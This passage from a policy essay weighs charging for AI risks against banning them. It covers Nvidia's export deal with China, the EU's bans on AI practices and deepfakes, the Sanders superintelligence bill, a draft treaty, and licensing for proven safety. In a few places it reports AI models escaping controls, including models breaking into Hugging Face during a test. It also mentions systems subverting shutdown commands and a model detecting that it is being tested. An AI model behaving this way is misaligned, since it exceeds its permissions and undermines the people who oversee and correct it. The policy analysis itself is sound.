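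Two days later, a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in other countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (December 2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will give Chinese companies remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. About 570 chips at the January rule's performance ceiling would reach that amount.

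### What the payment told people

The episode provides more evidence about how people interpreted the payment than about its effect on sales. Politicians from both parties took the H20 deal as a sign that the restrictions were for sale. Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar might have opposed the exports even if Nvidia had paid nothing, so their reaction is weak evidence about the payment itself. Reinsch's reaction is stronger evidence, because he objected to the charge even though he thought both sides of the security debate were probably mistaken.

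The restrictions looked negotiable partly because of the payment, but also because the administration had agreed to reopen H20 sales as part of its deal with Beijing, a month before Trump announced the charge. Granting licences in exchange for Chinese concessions might have signalled much the same thing as granting them for cash.

The ban had also never treated selling AI chips as wrong in itself. Nvidia sells the same chips to American companies, and according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested in November that Nvidia might be able to sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The ban expressed a judgement about danger, so the critics mostly feared a loss of credibility. If people learn about risks from laws, as McAdams argues, a government that gives up billions of dollars in exports to keep a ban shows that it takes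 the danger seriously. By the same reasoning, other governments may infer from a 15 percent charge that it never thought the danger was great. Allies might then be less willing to restrict their own exports, though Krishnamoorthi offered no evidence that any had changed their minds.

The administration could have reduced this risk by publishing an estimate of the harm and explaining why a quarter of a chip's value was enough to cover it. Foreign officials could have disputed the estimate, but they would have had less reason to think that the United States was simply selling permission.

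## Prohibiting dangerous AI capabilities

Krishnamoorthi wanted the government to forbid chip sales that endangered national security rather than profit from them. Several governments now forbid certain kinds of AI regardless of what the developer would pay. So far these bans mainly target harms such as intrusive surveillance and fake sexual images, while models that could help with a biological or cyber attack face weaker rules.

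### What the law already forbids

The EU's AI Act has banned eight practices since February 2025. According to Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025), they include scoring people on personal data unrelated to the decision being made, reading workers' emotions through a webcam, and scraping faces from the internet to build huge databases. Most of the bans cover particular uses, so a company may still build software that can read emotions, even though employers may not use it on their staff.

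The EU added two more bans in 2026, after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people. The bans cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

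The new rules treat suppliers and users differently, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. A supplier breaks the law if it intended the system to produce such material, or if that result was foreseeable and the supplier did not take reasonable measures to prevent it. A user breaks the law only by using a system for that purpose. For general image generators, the ban therefore works much like liability for negligence, which Cooter classed as a sanction. A company with good filters complies even if someone occasionally gets round them, as long as it responds when it finds out.

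The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the bans, says they should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. It also allows for police work and for testers who check whether a system complies. A ban on biological or cyber capabilities would need a similar exception for testers, because somebody has to find out whether a model has them.

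Supporters of the new bans thought penalties after the event were inadequate. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped design the bans, as wanting to ban the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. The Romanian report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* says that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that removing an image after it had done its harm was not nearly enough.

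Britain and the United States have relied more on criminal law. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without consent, including one made with AI, and older federal laws cover realistic computer-generated images of child abuse. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced the same year, went further by making it an offence to possess, make or supply an AI tool designed to produce child abuse images. That comes closest to forbidding a capability, since a person could commit the offence without producing an image. But it covers only tools designed for that purpose, not general-purpose models.

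### Powers and duties for general-purpose models

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk that affects the whole EU, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses. This power could keep a dangerous model off the European market, but the Commission has to make its case against each model separately, so a developer does not know in advance which capabilities would lead to a withdrawal.

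Other rules for advanced models mostly require developers to look for dangers and report them. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer in California that discovers its model can help design a virus may still release it, unless the developer promised not to in its safety framework. The US federal government asks for less. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process through which developers can share models with the government before release.

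Duties to test and report make a later ban easier to design, because officials learn what models can do. These duties also express condemnation of dishonesty and carelessness, but they don't establish that there is anything engineers must not build.

### Proposals to forbid superintelligence

In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many AI researchers, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. The statement was too short to explain how a government would recognise or stop a forbidden project.

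In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Developers would then need the department's approval to deploy an advanced system. Al Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026) that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The bill was still in committee in November and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027.

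The bill's penalties show how seriously its sponsors regard the offence. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) compares to the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face a "corporate death penalty", requiring it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

Even dissolution might not deter a company that expected an enormous gain. Suppose a company worth $400 billion thought that superintelligence would make it worth $10 trillion more. If the company cared only about money, the government would have to catch it more than 96 percent of the time to make the attempt unprofitable. This is another case of Coffee's deterrence trap, and the usual solution is to threaten the people involved with prison.

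### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a worldwide ban would require. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the draft agreement, countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no permission.

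The draft also limits the hardware that people can own without supervision. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. At full speed, 16 of these chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need about two years to reach the banned level.

Countries would also restrict some research, because better methods let developers build the same model with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. The draft would still allow research on particular applications, such as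 medical diagnosis, and officials could exempt some larger training runs for those applications.

The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. Members would stop selling AI chips to countries outside the agreement. If a country pursued superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for this, and that the world would lose some useful AI while the ban lasted.

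### Why forbid instead of charging?

Charging for a risk makes sense if the person taking it can compensate the people harmed, or if the gains outweigh their loss. After a catastrophe that kills everyone, nobody would be left to compensate, and no gain could outweigh the loss. Even if an economist put a very high value on that outcome, the charge would also depend on its probability, which nobody can measure.

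When harm can't be reversed, waiting to learn more also has a value that an ordinary calculation of expected harm leaves out. Suppose a new AI system would be worth $1 trillion a year for ten years, but has a 1 percent chance of doing $300 trillion of permanent damage and bringing no benefit. Releasing it now is worth $6.9 trillion on average ($9.9 trillion in benefits minus $3 trillion in expected harm). If two years of research would reveal whether it is dangerous, waiting is worth 99 percent of eight years' benefits, or $7.92 trillion. Waiting is therefore better, even though releasing the system now would do more good than harm on average.

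A Pigouvian charge of $3 trillion could persuade a company to wait if it had no rivals and would receive all the system's benefits, since the charge would fall to zero once research showed that the system was safe. But if a rival might release a similar system first and take the market, the company has a reason to pay the charge and go ahead, and so does each rival. A ban on all of them removes this pressure to release first. However, the ban's value depends on what people learn while it lasts. If the research revealed nothing and the companies released the system after two years anyway, the ban would only have delayed the benefits by two years.

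Supporters also expect a ban to give engineers and investors a clear line. An engineer would have stronger grounds for refusing to work on an illegal project than on one his company may lawfully pursue by paying a fee, and he could report the illegal project to the police. Investors would have little reason to fund a product that nobody may sell. The Los Angeles Times reports that current employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. But these few employees already favour a ban, so their endorsement is weak evidence that others would obey it.

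### What the Biological Weapons Convention prevented

Supporters of a ban also hope it would create a stigma like the one attached to biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, and nearly 190 countries have joined it. No government openly claims a right to have biological weapons, and governments accused of breaking the treaty deny doing so.

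It is harder to say how much of this restraint the treaty produced. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and expected little military benefit from biological ones. The treaty may therefore have formalised a judgement that some governments had already made, as the Berkeley ordinance on dog mess may have done.

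The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it operated through Biopreparat, an agency that claimed to make medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

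The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could discover violations. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch violators. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to declare their weapons factories and let inspectors in. Countries have declared 97 factories, and Scher and colleagues report that inspectors have verified that most of them were destroyed.

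Stigma also did not make Soviet scientists speak out. No senior scientist revealed the programme to the West until Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, fourteen years after the treaty took effect. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The Soviet state would have punished anyone who spoke out, so employees of a private company in a democracy might come forward sooner. But the case is a reason not to rely on conscience to expose a secret AI project, especially if its staff think a rival country is running one too.

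The treaty has prevented terrorism only indirectly. Scruples did not stop members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo from spraying anthrax in Tokyo in 1993. The attack failed because they mistakenly used a harmless vaccine strain. A ban on dangerous capabilities would be meant to keep AI models from being able to correct such mistakes.

AI differs most from biological weapons in what countries would have to give up under a ban. Biological weapons had little military value and no commercial value, whereas companies expect to earn trillions of dollars from advanced AI. Stigma therefore seems more likely to work for a narrow ban, such as one on models built to design pathogens, than for a ban on highly capable AI in general.

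### Defence, rivals and weak enforcement

Banning a model that finds flaws in software, like deleting it, would take it from the hospitals that use it for defence, while criminals might get it elsewhere. The Biological Weapons Convention avoids this problem by allowing work for protective purposes. But someone doing that work could use it to cause harm. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in the United States, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines for the US Army.

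Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks will be much cheaper than any defence, and that even where defenders can eventually catch up, attackers may be ahead for a time. Their argument is stronger for biology than for software. A company can sometimes repair a software flaw and release the fix within days, whereas developing and producing a vaccine takes months. A government might do better to restrict who can use cyber capabilities, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, than to forbid them.

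Work may also move to another country. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't stop anyone else, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that only a worldwide ban would work. Someone less worried about extinction could use the same estimates to reject a national ban, because it would give up the country's lead for about six months of safety.

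A worldwide ban would also give developers a reason to work in secret. Large data centres are hard to hide, though, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could reward those who reported violations. Critics may fear that a government would use these powers to control people it disliked. The draft treaty's reply is that letting one company build superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a ban.

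A ban that officials don't enforce may teach people that the officials don't take it seriously. The EU's new ban is an early test of this. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible in the EU on the day the ban began. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators they needed, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

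One day is too short to judge a law. The Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta that day what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, and working through these companies may reach more users than pursuing each website. Philipp Hacker, a law professor whom Entrevue quotes, expects the ban to make such images harder to create and large companies more careful. But if the websites are still available in a year, their owners and users may conclude that nothing will happen to them, much as parents in Haifa seem to have learned that their day-care centres were lenient. The campaign group EDRi complained in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators had rushed the bans and bypassed the AI Act's own procedure for adding them.

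An unenforced ban on superintelligence would be worse than an unenforced ban on fake images. Only cautious developers would stop, so the most dangerous system might come from reckless ones.

### Drafting the ban

A legislature can base a ban on the outcome it fears, an ability that could lead to that outcome, or something easier to measure, such as computing power. The definitions of superintelligence in the Sanders bill mostly describe outcomes. One covers a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. That is what people fear, so a ban on it condemns the right thing. But a developer can't safely test whether a system meets that description, and by the time a prosecutor could prove that it did, the harm might already have happened.

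A broader definition is easier to apply but may cover too much. According to MeriTalk, a summary of the bill defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human thinking "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A chatbot better than most people at exams, translation and programming might already qualify. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Sanders's office justified the bill by citing existing systems that had escaped their controls, including OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

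The sponsors could answer that they do want to stop such systems. The bill would then ban much of today's industry as well as a future technology, and legislators should know that before they vote.

Lawmakers could instead ban a precursor, an ability that a system would need to do serious harm. The Sanders bill does this too, by covering systems that can subvert commands to shut down. A regulator could test for this ability in an isolated laboratory, or check whether a model can guide a novice through the difficult steps of growing a virus. The results would be much better evidence of danger than the amount of computing power. But the developer has to train the model before anyone can test it, so the forbidden ability may exist before the regulator can detect it. Testers may also miss an ability that a user later discovers.

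Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A developer can estimate the number of training operations in advance, and an inspector can check it. But the limit also stops harmless projects. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that people have used for ordinary work, would have been illegal under the draft because it took about three times the permitted computing power. As methods improve, a fixed limit also allows more dangerous models each year, so officials have to keep lowering it or slow research on those methods.

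Under the draft treaty, if a developer exceeds the measurable limits without permission, the other countries will legally presume that it is trying to build superintelligence. Prosecutors then don't have to prove what the system would have become. The presumption suits a treaty between suspicious governments better than a criminal trial, where a person could face prison for a harmless project that was too large.

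Lawmakers could also separate the two roles in domestic law by treating an unauthorised large training run as a licensing offence and reserving long prison terms for people who knowingly build a system with a forbidden ability or continue after an order to stop. This would follow Coffee's advice to keep the strongest condemnation for the worst conduct. It would also let officials revise the computing limit without changing what counts as a serious crime.

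### A licence for proven safety

Besides banning an AI system permanently or selling permission for it, a government can forbid the system until its developer proves that it is safe enough, as it does with medicines. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States pays the Food and Drug Administration more than $4 million to review its application. The agency bases its decision on the evidence, so a company can't get a dangerous drug approved by paying more.

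The licences for H200 chips combined the two ideas by limiting the chips' performance and who could buy them, and by requiring Nvidia to pay a duty. If the government had charged only the cost of inspection, the restrictions would have looked less negotiable, and the government would have had less financial reason to approve sales.

The two kinds of licence also give developers different incentives. A company refused a licence that depends on payment can offer more money, while a company refused one that depends on safety has to improve its system or find better evidence. A small company with a safe model can therefore get a safety-based licence when a richer one with a dangerous model can't. The Sanders bill would require safety-based approval once the pause ended, and Guerreiro and colleagues' policy of testing before release works similarly.

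Deciding what counts as proof is difficult. Suppose a regulator will license a model only if the chance that it gives dangerous help when asked is below 1 in 10,000. If a model fails each test with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, the regulator would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. For a limit of 1 in a million, it would need about 3 million.

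A computer can run that many tests, but they provide this assurance only if they resemble what real attackers will try and the model behaves the same way after release. Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI system may be able to detect that it is being tested. And no one can run thousands of trials of a superintelligence to see how often it escapes human control. If a licence to train such a system required convincing proof of safety, the requirement would amount to a ban until researchers found another way to provide that proof.
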